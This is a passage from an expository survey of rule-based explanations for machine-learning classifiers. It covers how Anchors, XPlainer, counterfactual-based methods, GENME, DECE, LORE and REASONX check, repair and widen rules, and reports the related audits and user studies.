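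If a rule already has exceptions, one contrasting case is not enough to show that a term is worth keeping. The term helps only if the stated class is less common among the cases it excludes than among the cases it lets in. Watson and colleagues give the example of Anne, a loan applicant who wonders how necessary a college degree is.

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 |
| Refused | 45 | 40 |

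Only a third of the successful applicants have a degree, so its necessity for approval is 1/3. An older definition uses the share of people without a degree who are refused, which is 4/5. Watson and colleagues argue that the older figure greatly overstates the need for a degree. The precision of the rule "if the applicant has a degree, then approve" supports them. Although the term about the degree has 40 witnesses, dropping it and approving everyone raises the precision from 10% to 15%.

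Testing terms one at a time can also miss a shorter rule. Suppose 70% of cases have neither a nor b, 10% have both, 10% have only a, and 10% have only b. A classifier labels cases positive if they have both or neither. The rule "if a and b, then positive" has a precision of 100%. Dropping either term reduces it to 50%, but dropping both gives 80%. Someone who required 75% and tested each term separately would keep both, even though the rule with no terms meets the requirement.

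SHAP values, a common way of scoring features, measure something similar. Watson and colleagues show that a feature's score is its average gain in sufficiency when it joins a set of other features. For the refused applicant, with the eight cases equally common, the scores for the refusal are 10/24 for the lack of a guarantor, 7/24 for high debt and −2/24 for steady income. Steady income has a non-zero score although it appears in no minimal rule for this refusal, because the average includes rules that are not sufficient. One such rule is "if there is no guarantor, then refuse", whose precision falls from 75% to 50% when steady income is added. A non-zero SHAP value therefore does not prove that a term matters to a sufficient rule.

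Mothilal, Tan and colleagues use contrasting cases to measure how necessary and how sufficient a feature is. They ask a program such as DiCE for a set number of contrasting cases while letting only that feature change. The feature's necessity is the share of those cases the program can find. To measure sufficiency, they hold the feature fixed, let all the others change, and see how far the number of contrasting cases found falls. They applied both measures to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, for 200 cases from each of three datasets. On German credit data with 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and most were often below 30%. On two of the datasets, holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference to the number found. On the third, even the dominant feature, a grade the loan company assigned, had a sufficiency below 20%.

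These scores show that a high rank from LIME or SHAP doesn't mean a feature can change the decision or guarantee it. They are less reliable as evidence that a feature has no effect, because changing one feature while keeping the others the same is the test that missed the effect of the new thread. The score also counts distinct contrasting cases, so a yes-or-no feature, which has only one other value, can supply at most one of the four or eight the researchers asked for.

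A decisive feature can also have low necessity when a decision has two grounds. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a bank that refused a loan to Alice because of her gender and to Bob because of his bad credit. Following Judea Pearl, the paper measures a factor's necessity as the probability that the outcome would have been different without it. Bob's bad credit scores 0.90 and his gender 0, as expected. Alice's gender scores only 0.045, while her credit scores 0.18 even though the bank never evaluated it, so an auditor who relied on necessity alone would rank her gender below her credit. As with the debt and the bankruptcy, removing one ground for refusal leaves the other. The paper therefore adds a measure of sufficiency, the probability that a factor would bring about the refusal in a case where neither the factor nor the refusal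 is present.

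## Programs that check, repair and shorten rules

Testing every term of a rule by hand is rarely practical, because it can take thousands of queries to the classifier. Programs can do the testing, and they are worth using on rules that other programs have written. Anchors, the best-known program for explaining single decisions by rules, uses samples to estimate whether a rule is good enough. Solvers have since found exceptions to most of the rules it produced on several standard datasets.

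### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors needs only the classifier's answers. It starts with an empty rule, which covers every case, and adds terms until the rule is precise enough.

1. Extend the current rule in every possible way by one term that is true of the original case. Each extension is a candidate.
2. For each candidate, generate random cases that satisfy it and get the classifier's answers. The share that get the original case's class is an estimate of the candidate's precision.
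3. Take more samples for the candidates whose estimates are too close to separate, then keep the best ten.
4. Stop when a candidate's precision is at least 95% with high confidence, and return the one with the largest coverage if several qualify. Otherwise, repeat from step 1 with the ten survivors.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the condition in step 4 as

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where A is the rule, τ (tau) is the required precision, 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong estimate, 0.05. For tables of data, each random case keeps the values that the rule requires and takes all its other features from one recorded case.

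This does not make the rule sufficient. A target of 95% allows one exception in twenty, and the program can meet it without finding rarer ones. If a rule fails for one case in a thousand, a sample of 100 cases will contain no exceptions about 90% of the time. Finding one would not lead the program to reject the rule, because a precision of 99.9% is well above the target. The samples also leave out any combination of the remaining features that no recorded case has. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that two of their rules could apply to the same case and predict different classes, which is impossible if both rules are sufficient.

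Anchors can also leave redundant terms in a rule, because its search only adds terms. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady income and low debt, and also applicants who have a guarantor and either own a home or have savings. These five yes-or-no features give 32 possible cases. One approved applicant has a steady income, low debt and a guarantor, but no home or savings. If the 32 cases are equally common, "has a guarantor" is the most precise single term for this applicant, at 81%, compared with 69% for a steady income or low debt. A program that kept only the best candidate at each step would start with the guarantor, then add steady income (88%) and low debt (100%). Steady income and low debt are enough without the guarantor, but the program never removes that term.

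Keeping ten candidates prevents the mistake in this small example, because the pair "steady income and low debt" is among them. With dozens of features, the program keeps only ten of hundreds of candidates, and it can discard one term of a good pair before trying it with the other. The program also accepts any candidate with a precision within 0.1 of the best, so it can choose a term that the classifier never uses over one that would have raised the precision by several points.

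In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) analysed an idealised version of the program for text, which tries every possible rule and returns the shortest one that meets the target. They proved that this version never includes a word the classifier ignores, since dropping the word would shorten the rule without lowering its precision. Such words therefore come from the shortcuts in the search, not from the 95% target. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the same team point out that the released program isn't designed to find the best rule. When a prediction is easy, several rules may qualify, and the program picks one at random.

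A rule with exceptions can still help people predict a classifier's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers for new cases, and let them say "I don't know". After seeing one Anchors rule for a model of income, the students answered 43% of the questions and got them all right. After one explanation from LIME, which gives each feature a weight, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right. With the rule, the students could tell when they did not know enough to answer. After a second explanation, accuracy on this dataset was similar (87% with Anchors and 90% with LIME). On a dataset about reoffending, students were equally accurate with either method after one explanation (98%), but much more accurate with Anchors after two (96%, compared with 73% for LIME).

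### The pit viper and the toad

A solver can check a rule against all possible cases if it has a full description of the classifier. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes XPlainer, a program that does this for boosted trees, which are tree ensembles that add up the scores of their trees. XPlainer translates the trees into logical constraints for the solver.

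1. Ask the solver for a counterexample to the rule.
2. If there is one, repair the rule. Go back to the full description of the original case, which is always a sufficient rule, and drop its features one at a time, restoring any whose loss lets in a counterexample. Try the features outside the faulty rule first, so that its own terms have the best chance of surviving.
3. If there is no counterexample, try dropping the rule's own terms in the same way.

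Step 2 usually produces a longer rule than the faulty one, but the new rule may lack some of the old terms.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, each tree tests one condition, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
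| Amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

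The model correctly classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule "if there is no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, then reptile". The toad in the data is a counterexample, since it also has none of these features but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A sparrow would be another, since its feathers give the bird class 0.2853.

Two of the rule's four terms, hair and teeth, have no effect because none of the model's trees test for them. The other two, milk and fins, do matter. If the viper gave milk and nothing else about it changed, the model would classify it as a mammal, and if it had fins, as a fish. But a rule with only those two terms leaves the results of five of the model's seven tests unspecified. Those results can combine in 32 ways, and the model predicts "reptile" for three of them.

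XPlainer starts its repair with everything in the viper's record. The table tracks the features the model uses, plus hair and teeth, in the order the record lists them. The last four are the terms from Anchors.

| Feature tried | Best rival if the feature is free | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No feathers | bird, 0.2853 | keep |
| Backbone | invertebrate, 0.1088 | keep |
| Venomous | none | drop |
| No legs | bug, 0.1842 | keep |
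| Tail | amphibian, 0.0079 | keep |
| No hair | none | drop |
| No milk | mammal, 0.3615 | keep |
| No teeth | none | drop |
| No fins | fish, 0.1946 | keep |

Without the term "venomous", the reptile score can fall to −0.0445, but it is still the highest because the remaining features keep every other class at −0.0537 or below. With "venomous" removed, the rule needs the tail, because a tailless animal scores 0.0079 as an amphibian. The repaired rule is "if there are no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail, then reptile".

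Trying to remove "has a tail" before "is venomous" gives a different rule. While "is venomous" is still in the rule, the reptile score stays at 0.0290, which is higher than any score the amphibian class can reach, so "has a tail" can be removed. "Is venomous" then has to stay. There are therefore two minimal rules, which share five terms and differ only in whether the sixth is "has a tail" or "is venomous". A reader who sees only the rule with the tail might conclude that venom doesn't affect the decision, although it is the only feature the reptile tree tests.

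The duality between rules and change sets gives the same result. Changing any one of the answers about feathers, backbone, six legs, milk or fins changes the viper's class, so every sufficient rule needs all five terms. The only other minimal change set is the tail and the venom together. The toad differs from the viper on only those two questions, and the rule from Anchors includes neither.

The same model classifies a bear as a mammal, and XPlainer reduces the explanation to one term, "gives milk". A score of 0.3615 is higher than any other class can reach. The reptile class can score at most 0.0290, so a rule for a reptile has to exclude most of the other classes one by one.

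### The 2019 audit

Ignatiev and colleagues then trained boosted trees on five real datasets, with 50 trees per class and each tree at most three questions deep. They ran Anchors on every distinct case and used XPlainer to check each rule it produced. The results date from 2019 and apply to boosted trees.

| Dataset | Rules checked | With a counterexample | Sufficient but can be shortened | Sufficient and minimal |
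|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Bad loans (Lending Club) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On four of the five datasets, most of Anchors' rules had exceptions, and the rules were often too short to be sufficient. On the German credit data, they used 2.2 features on average, while XPlainer's minimal rules needed 9.0. On the Lending Club data, where 1.4 features were enough on average, Anchors' rules used 1.3 and were nearly always correct.

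These figures are compatible with Anchors meeting its own target. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on the same North Carolina data, with a different set of boosted trees, its rules were right for an average of 94.8% of the new cases they covered. A rule that is right 95% of the time has exceptions, and the audit counts any rule with even one exception as faulty. The audit does not measure how many exceptions a rule has. It also does not check whether anyone like them exists, and the solver may combine features that never occur together.

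XPlainer tried to shorten a rule only after finding it sufficient, so the audit doesn't measure how often Anchors includes terms that do nothing. The pit viper rule has two such terms, but the audit would count it only among the rules with a counterexample. In the column for rules that can be shortened, the 0.2% for German credit is two of the three sufficient rules. About two-thirds of the sufficient rules could be shortened for the North Carolina data, and about 8% for Adult.

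Ignatiev and colleagues also turned LIME's explanations into rules by taking its highest-ranked features. Counterexamples existed for 61.3%, 24.0%, 94.1%, 71.9% and 85.3% of these rules, in the order of the table. LIME did better than Anchors on every dataset except Lending Club, but the researchers set the number of features for LIME based on a minimal rule that XPlainer had already found for the same case. Anchors used its own criterion for when to stop adding features.

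Checking took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per rule on average. Repair took under half a second on four datasets and about eight seconds on German credit. Finding the shortest possible rule, instead of one that just has no redundant term, took about a minute on German credit and shortened the average rule from 9.0 features to 6.3.

### Building a rule from contrasting cases

XPlainer needs a description of the classifier that a solver can handle, whereas Geng and colleagues need only a program that finds counterfactuals. They use it to find a contrasting case that satisfies the current rule. Such a case is by definition a counterexample, and it shows which terms would exclude it.

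In their example, a bank has refused a 50-year-old customer with four open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The rule so far is "if the customer is at most 50 and has at least four accounts, then refuse". The finder returns two customers who satisfy this rule but whom the bank would approve.

| | Age | Accounts | Income | Debt | Terms that would exclude this customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
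| Refused customer | 50 | 4 | 500 | 10,000 | |
| First counterexample | 50 | 5 | 900 | 10,000 | accounts at most 4; income at most 500 |
| Second counterexample | 50 | 4 | 600 | 2,000 | income at most 500; debt at least 10,000 |

The new rule has to exclude both customers. The term "income is at most 500" does that, and so does the pair "at most four accounts" and "debt is at least 10,000". The program tries both and runs the finder again on each. If neither version has more counterexamples, it chooses the one with the income term because it is shorter. Each round adds only terms that exclude a known counterexample, which is a better reason for including a term than a slightly higher estimate of precision. A later term can still make an earlier one redundant. For example, age may no longer matter once income is in the rule. One version of the program therefore ends by trying to drop each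 term.

The cleanest test used 1,000 artificial classifiers. Each was a rule with two, four, six or eight terms, so the correct rule was known. Both programs that used counterfactuals recovered the exact rule every time. A third program, which searched for rules without counterfactuals, missed at least one term in 11% of the eight-term rules. When the true rule had six terms, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors were sufficient, and most of the sufficient ones contained redundant terms.

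For real classifiers, nobody knew the right rules, so Geng and colleagues called a rule consistent if their counterfactual finder, GeCo, could find no exception to it. About 87% of the rules from Anchors failed this test on the Adult data. The rules from both counterfactual programs always passed on Adult and on a set of credit card data, where the classifiers were single decision trees. With neural networks, the two programs' failure rates were 9% and 1% on credit risk data, and 16% and 23% on Yelp reviews.

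This comparison used GeCo both to build the rules and to test them. The counterfactual programs stop when GeCo finds no exception, so they should nearly always pass a second GeCo search. They failed on the neural networks because GeCo is unstable there and found exceptions on the second search that it had missed on the first. A rule that passes may therefore still have exceptions. The failures are reliable results because each comes with a counterexample. The comparison on artificial classifiers is also reliable.

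Geng and colleagues also report that rules from Anchors usually had three or four redundant terms, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues could shorten only about 8% of the sufficient rules on Adult in their 2019 audit. The two teams used different classifiers and counted terms differently. Geng and colleagues treat "age is exactly 50" as two terms, "at most 50" and "at least 50", and often only one of them is needed. Ignatiev and colleagues count features, so they treat all the limits a rule sets on age as one term.

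### Rules from records alone

Sometimes a person who wants to check a rule can't see inside the classifier and isn't allowed to query it, and has only a file of past decisions. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, compute minimal rules from such a file. Their method compares the original case with every recorded case in another class. The features that differ in each comparison form a change set. Any set of features that includes at least one from every change set gives a rule with no exceptions in the file.

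In the example, a case with four yes-or-no features, (1,1,1,1), is in class 1. The file contains seven of the sixteen possible cases, including this one, and four of the seven are in class 0.

| Recorded case in class 0 | Features that differ from (1,1,1,1) |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0,0,1,0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 1, 2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 1, 4 |

Feature 1 is in every list, so the rule "if feature 1 is 1, then class 1" has no exceptions in the file. Neither does the rule that fixes features 2 and 4. Adding the other nine possible cases brings in (1,0,1,1), which is in class 0 and differs from the original only on feature 2. The one-term rule is now false and needs feature 2 as well, while the rule with features 2 and 4 still has no exceptions. New records can make more terms necessary in a rule, but they can never make an existing term unnecessary.

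The guarantee therefore covers only the cases in the file. Geng and colleagues tested an older program, MinSetCover, which also checks its rules only against recorded cases. On the Adult data, 97.4% of its rules had exceptions among the possible cases outside the file. If the classifier is available for questions, its answers to new cases can be added to the file, so that the rules are checked against more of the possible cases.

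Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their method on 30 datasets with up to 250 features and, in the largest, over a million rows. Finding all the minimal change sets took more than 250 seconds on seven of them and almost nine hours on the slowest. After that, finding a minimal rule took at most 71 seconds.

### Widening the terms

A sufficient rule can be correct and still cover almost nobody. If it requires an income of exactly £50,000 and a debt of exactly £30,000, it doesn't apply to someone who earns a pound more. The remedy is to widen each value into a range, as far as possible without changing the predicted class.

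*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) compares two ways to do this. The first, Onestep, takes one feature at a time and uses a solver to find the nearest contrasting case, which is the closest value at which the class could change. It sets the limit of that feature's term just short of this value, then moves on to the next feature.

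The lender that scores applicants on income and debt shows the drawback. It refused an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30, in thousands of pounds. If Onestep begins with income, it can raise the limit to just under 62.5. It then cannot lower the minimum debt below 30, because an applicant with an income just under 62.5 and a debt slightly below 30 would be approved. The rule becomes "if income is below 62.5 and debt is at least 30, then refuse".

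The second method, Twostep, widens each feature's range only part of the way in the first round, then uses the remaining room in a second. If it goes halfway in the first round, income stops at 56.25 and debt at 27.5. In the second round, income can rise to just under 59.4, but debt must stay at 27.5. The rule is now "if income is below 59.4 and debt is at least 27.5, then refuse". Both methods' rules are sufficient, and neither contains the other, so which one covers more people depends on the applicants.

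In tests on 12 datasets, Twostep usually covered at least as many recorded cases as Onestep. The largest average gain, 72.6%, was for a neural network that classifies glass samples, where a rule covered 2.52 of the 214 samples instead of 1.46. For neural networks on five of the datasets, with 13 to 34 features, the average rule covered between 1.00 and 1.07 recorded cases even after widening, so it explained almost nothing beyond the original case. Anchors avoids such narrow rules by accepting exceptions. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, its rules for boosted trees covered between 5% and 28% of new cases.

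### Rules for language models

Solvers cannot yet check a large language model's decisions in this way, so rules for these models still come from sampling. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces the computation this sampling takes by reusing earlier rules. The program stores the short, imprecise rules that Anchors builds before it reaches a final one. For a new text, it retrieves the stored rule of the most similar text, replaces each word in the rule with the closest word in the new text, and adds terms until the rule reaches the usual 95% precision.

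For film reviews classified by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59 and the number of samples by 87%. The rules grew from 4.3 words to 5.4 on average, and their coverage fell slightly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to borrowed words that suit the new text poorly, which force the program to add others to restore precision. The faster method therefore produces rules with more terms that may contribute little, and these rules can have exceptions, as those from Anchors can.

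A language model can also state a reason for its own label, and the test of terms applies to that reason. Suppose a model labels the review "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" positive and cites the word "best". If replacing only "best" makes the label negative, the new review is a witness for the word. If the model labels "The best thing about this film is that it ends" negative, that review is a counterexample to the claim that "best" is enough for a positive label. Each check requires one query to the model.

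Kalyvas and colleagues ran something close to the first check by having models change only the words the models had cited. In the film reviews where this changed the label (83% of them for the largest Qwen model), the cited words mattered as a group, but some may have had no effect, since the model could change several at once. The other 17% are weaker evidence that the cited words didn't matter, because the model chose the replacements itself and different ones might have changed the label.

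## Tools that show people a rule beside its contrasting cases

Programs that repair rules use contrasting cases internally and show the reader only the finished rule. Other tools also show the cases, so that a person can see what each term in the rule does. The idea comes from early machine learning research. Patrick Winston's MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), concerned programs that learn concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks, including near misses, which narrowly fail to be arches.

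### One difference at a time

Winston demonstrated the method in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* (2010). The program starts with a description of one arch, in which two upright blocks support a third. The teacher then shows it the blocks without the support and labels this a non-arch. The two descriptions differ only in the missing support, so the program records that an arch must have it. In the next near miss, the support is back but the upright blocks touch, and the program learns that they must not. Each lesson takes a single example, which Winston contrasts with learning from 10,000 trials.

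A near miss of this kind is a witness for a term because it breaks only that requirement and falls outside the concept. If the blocks had touched and also lacked support, the program could not have determined which fault disqualified them.

Winston's teacher uses near misses to teach a program a concept. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) proposed in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss* that near misses could also help people understand a concept that a program has learned.

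### Near misses in a family tree

Their program, GENME, explains rules learned by inductive logic programming, a method that derives logical rules from examples and known facts. One example uses a family tree of ten people and this learned rule:

A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B.

Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate. GENME finds near misses for this case in four steps.

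1. Replace a condition of the rule by its opposite. The user supplies the opposites, here male and female, and parent and child.
2. List every pair of recorded people who are not grandfather and grandchild. There are 96 such pairs.
3. Keep the pairs that satisfy the changed rule.
4. Rank them by how many of the three people differ from Ian, Tom and Kate, and put the pair with the fewest differences first.

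The user has to supply opposites because a plain "not" is often too vague. In a world of blocks, for example, "not large" could mean small or medium.

Changing "male" to "female" leads to Jodie, Kate's grandmother. She is also Tom's parent, so only one of the three people changes. Changing "parent" to "child" leads to Mat, Ian's grandson, and two people change.

The grandmother shows that the rule needs "male". The grandson, Mat, is a cruder test of "parent" because GENME reversed both parent conditions at once. His case shows that the direction of descent matters, but not that the rule needs each condition. The same family tree contains cases that would test them separately. Mat is Tom's child and Tom is Kate's parent, so pairing Mat with Kate, as her brother, breaks only the first parent condition. Ian is Tom's parent and Tom is Jodie's child, so pairing Ian with Jodie breaks only the second.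 GENME could find both cases if the user let it reverse one condition at a time.

Only 8 of the 96 pairs fit one of the changed rules. The ranking matters more in another example from the paper, where a learned rule marks a file as irrelevant if it is older than another file of the same type in its folder. When GENME changed "older" to "newer", 68 of 80 candidate files fit the changed rule, but only one ranked nearest to the original case.

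GENME can only draw contrasting cases from people already in the family tree. If the tree included no grandmothers, the program would find no case that shows why the rule needs the term "male". It also checks every candidate, which Rabold and colleagues say is not feasible when the records cover many individuals.

A simpler approach is to pick the most similar recorded case from the other class. Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, did this for videos of faces showing pain or disgust, which are easy to confuse. They described each video as a set of facial movements, or of the ways those movements overlap in time. One of their two similarity measures divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across both. Explanations based on the most similar videos were shorter than those based on dissimilar ones,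 because there were fewer differences to list.

The most similar recorded case can still differ in several ways. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, describe a tool for people who write and debug rules. It compares a refused loan applicant with an approved one who has half the monthly debt, a lower debt-to-income ratio and a credit score of 700 instead of 680. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the credit score mattered. The tool can also print the rule behind the refusal, which mentions only the debt-to-income ratio.

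### How people rated near misses

In an online experiment, Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people, aged 18 to 64, to judge four kinds of explanation: a general rule, an example of the concept, a near miss and a far miss. Both misses are cases outside the concept, but the far miss differs from the example in more ways. In the family part, participants imagined explaining the word "grandfather" to Kate, a friend from a culture with different family terms. The near miss was her grandmother and the far miss was Ian's grandson. In the other part, they imagined teaching a five-year-old what an arch is. The near miss had touching pillars, and the far miss also had a roof of the wrong shape.

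Participants first compared the four explanations two at a time and chose the more helpful one in each pair. The table shows each explanation's share of all choices. Each explanation appeared in half of the comparisons, so the highest possible share is 50%.

| | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 43% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| Arches | 30% | 45% | 18% | 8% |

Near misses did better than far misses in both domains but won only about a third of their comparisons. Participants then rated how helpful each explanation was for three purposes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (absolutely).

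| Purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family: understanding the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Family: understanding one example | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Family: understanding what falls outside | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arches: understanding the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arches: understanding one example | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
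| Arches: understanding what falls outside | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

People therefore saw near misses as a poor way to convey a concept but the best way to show where it ends. For arches, the near miss did only slightly better than the far miss, and Rabold and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. They suggest that almost any negative example may be enough for such a simple concept. The wording may also have mattered. The family explanation described Jodie as female and a grandmother, while the arch explanation only labelled a structure as a near miss, so participants had to notice the touching pillars themselves.

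Participants also compared combinations of two explanations. A rule with a near miss did not come first in either domain, though Rabold and colleagues had expected that it might work best and single it out as helpful in their conclusion. In the family domain, it came second with 21% of choices, behind a rule with an example, which got 32% (the highest possible share was 33%). For arches, it came fourth with 14%, and an example with a near miss came first with 27%.

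All these figures measure people's opinions about helpfulness. Rabold and colleagues suggest that near misses could stop people from including cases that don't belong, but they did not ask anyone to classify new structures or relatives. In other experiments, how well people felt they understood a classifier was a poor guide to how well they could predict its output. The participants in Rabold and colleagues' study were also thinking about how to teach a concept, and someone checking a rule for terms that make no difference might value near misses more.

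### Testing a rule of one's own

GENME explains rules that a program has learned. DECE (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) lets a user propose a rule about a classifier and look for evidence against it. For example, a doctor might suppose that a model predicts no diabetes for anyone under 30 with a body mass index (BMI) under 35.

1. The user sets a range for each feature in the rule. DECE collects the recorded cases that fall within these ranges.
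2. For each feature in turn, DECE starts from the recorded cases and searches for contrasting ones. The chosen feature may take any value, but the others must stay within the rule's ranges.
3. For each feature, DECE draws a chart of the recorded values above a chart of the contrasting values, and a box marks the range that the rule allows.
4. The user keeps, narrows or abandons the rule.

A contrasting case outside the box shows that that feature's term matters, and one inside the box is a counterexample to the rule. Grey bars count the recorded cases for which DECE found no contrasting case. Its search relies on gradients, as DiCE's does, so it may miss contrasting cases that exist. Cheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a rule cannot be invalidated if the search finds no counterexample.

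In an example of how DECE is used, an imaginary medical student named Emma explores a neural network trained on the records of 768 women. Her first rule is that the model predicts no diabetes for patients under 40 with glucose under 100. The rule holds for all 167 recorded patients who meet these conditions, but DECE generates several hypothetical patients who also meet them and whom the model predicts to have diabetes. Emma then adds conditions to the rule to exclude these cases.

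| Contrasting cases within the rule | Term that Emma adds |
|---|---|
| high BMI | BMI under 35 |
| high score for family history of diabetes | family history score under 0.6 |
| very many pregnancies | about six pregnancies at most |
| blood pressure of 0, probably a missing entry | blood pressure of at least 40 |

The final rule covers 86 patients, and DECE finds no counterexample to it. However, Emma's conclusion leaves out the tested rule's conditions on pregnancies and blood pressure, and raises its limit on family history to 0.8. DECE had already found counterexamples to a rule without those two conditions, so her conclusion is false of the model.

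Emma also notices that the program keeps lowering blood pressure as it searches. She reads that a complication of diabetes can cause low blood pressure, and Cheng and colleagues describe this as new knowledge. But the search shows only what affects the model's prediction, so Emma has made the same kind of mistake as the people in Tešić and Hahn's experiment who recommended office plants as a way to earn more.

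A second walk-through supports the tool more strongly. Billy, an imaginary developer, wants to know whether a credit model treats men and women differently. He selects men with good jobs and above-moderate savings who want a car loan of less than 6,000 Deutschmarks for less than 40 months. The model rates all 56 of them as good risks. It also rates 29 of the 30 women who meet the same conditions as good risks, so the records show almost no difference.

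For the men, DECE finds no contrasting cases within the rule's ranges, and their rating changes only if the loan exceeds 10,000 marks. For the women, it finds many, including some with loans under 6,000 marks. These cases are evidence that the term "male" matters in a rule that predicts a good rating.

The examples of Emma and Billy show what DECE can do, but not whether real users would succeed with it. Cheng and colleagues interviewed three medical students, who had a 30-minute introduction and then 20 minutes to explore the diabetes model. Two found DECE easy to use, and the third misread the lines in one display until she saw more examples. Two of the three doubted that patients should use it on their own. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found a fault in a rule or ended up with a correct one. They planned larger studies with developers, data scientists and lay people.

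### A rule with counterfactual rules

DECE users must start with a rule in mind. LORE produces both the rule and the contrasts for a single decision (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*).

1. Generate artificial cases near the original with an evolutionary search. Half of the search looks for cases that the classifier puts in the same class as the original, and half for cases in the other class.
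2. Train a decision tree to reproduce the classifier's answers for these cases.
3. Follow the original case through the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule.
4. Find the paths to the other class that require the fewest changes to the original case. These are the counterfactual rules.

In the paper's example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks to borrow 10,000. The rule is "if age is at most 25, there is no job and the amount is over 5,000, then deny". One counterfactual rule grants the loan to someone over 25 who borrows at most 5,000, and another grants it to a clerk with a car. Guidotti and colleagues point out that such rules describe a whole group of contrasting cases, whereas most methods return one case at a time. Each of these two rules changes two features, so neither tests a single term on its own.

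Another example, from data on reoffending, comes closer to such a test. The rule predicts high risk for a person who is at most 39, African-American and a repeat offender. The counterfactual rules change only age, to over 40, or only race, to Native American, which shows that both terms affect the tree's answer. The lack of a counterfactual rule for repeat offending doesn't make that term redundant, because LORE lists only the smallest changes to this person's record. The term could still matter for someone who differs in a feature outside the rule.

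LORE's rule and contrasting cases describe the tree, which stands in for the classifier. If the tree is wrong about a contrasting case, a person could make the change and still get the same decision from the classifier. LORE assumes that it can query the classifier as often as necessary, so anyone who uses it can check a contrasting case by submitting it to the classifier.

### Queries under the user's own conditions

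LORE selects which contrasts to show, whereas *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets the user specify them. It also works with a decision tree, and translates each path through the tree into linear equations and inequalities. The user adds conditions in the same form, and a solver finds the cases that satisfy all the constraints.

REASONX accepts questions that combine features, so a tree with one question can exactly represent the lender that scores applicants on income and debt together. Suppose a user describes the refused applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 (in thousands of pounds), and asks for an approved applicant with the same debt.

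- The answer is any income of 62.5 or more.
- If the user adds that income cannot exceed 60, there is no answer.
- If the user then lets the debt change, an income of 60 is enough with a debt of 28 or less.

The user may also specify only part of the original case, such as the debt. The query then covers every refused applicant with that debt.

A user can test a term of a rule with one such query, and the solver's answer is conclusive for the tree. The user has to set the required confidence low enough, because REASONX ignores paths with less confident predictions and could miss a contrasting case there.

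The tree can be the classifier itself or a stand-in for a more complex one. For a stand-in, REASONX estimates how often the original classifier agrees with each contrastive rule. It draws 10,000 random cases that satisfy the rule and reports the share that the original classifier assigns to the class the rule predicts. In one example, a tree with three levels of questions agreed with a more complex income model on 92.1% of held-out cases, while the estimate for one contrastive rule was 99.8%. The samples ignore correlations between features, so the share could differ among real people.

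State and colleagues also trained local stand-ins, which imitate a classifier only near one case. They varied the numerical features and kept the categorical ones fixed. A tree trained on the resulting cases can't learn how the classifier responds to sex or occupation, so users can't learn anything about the classifier by searching the tree for a contrasting case that changes either one.

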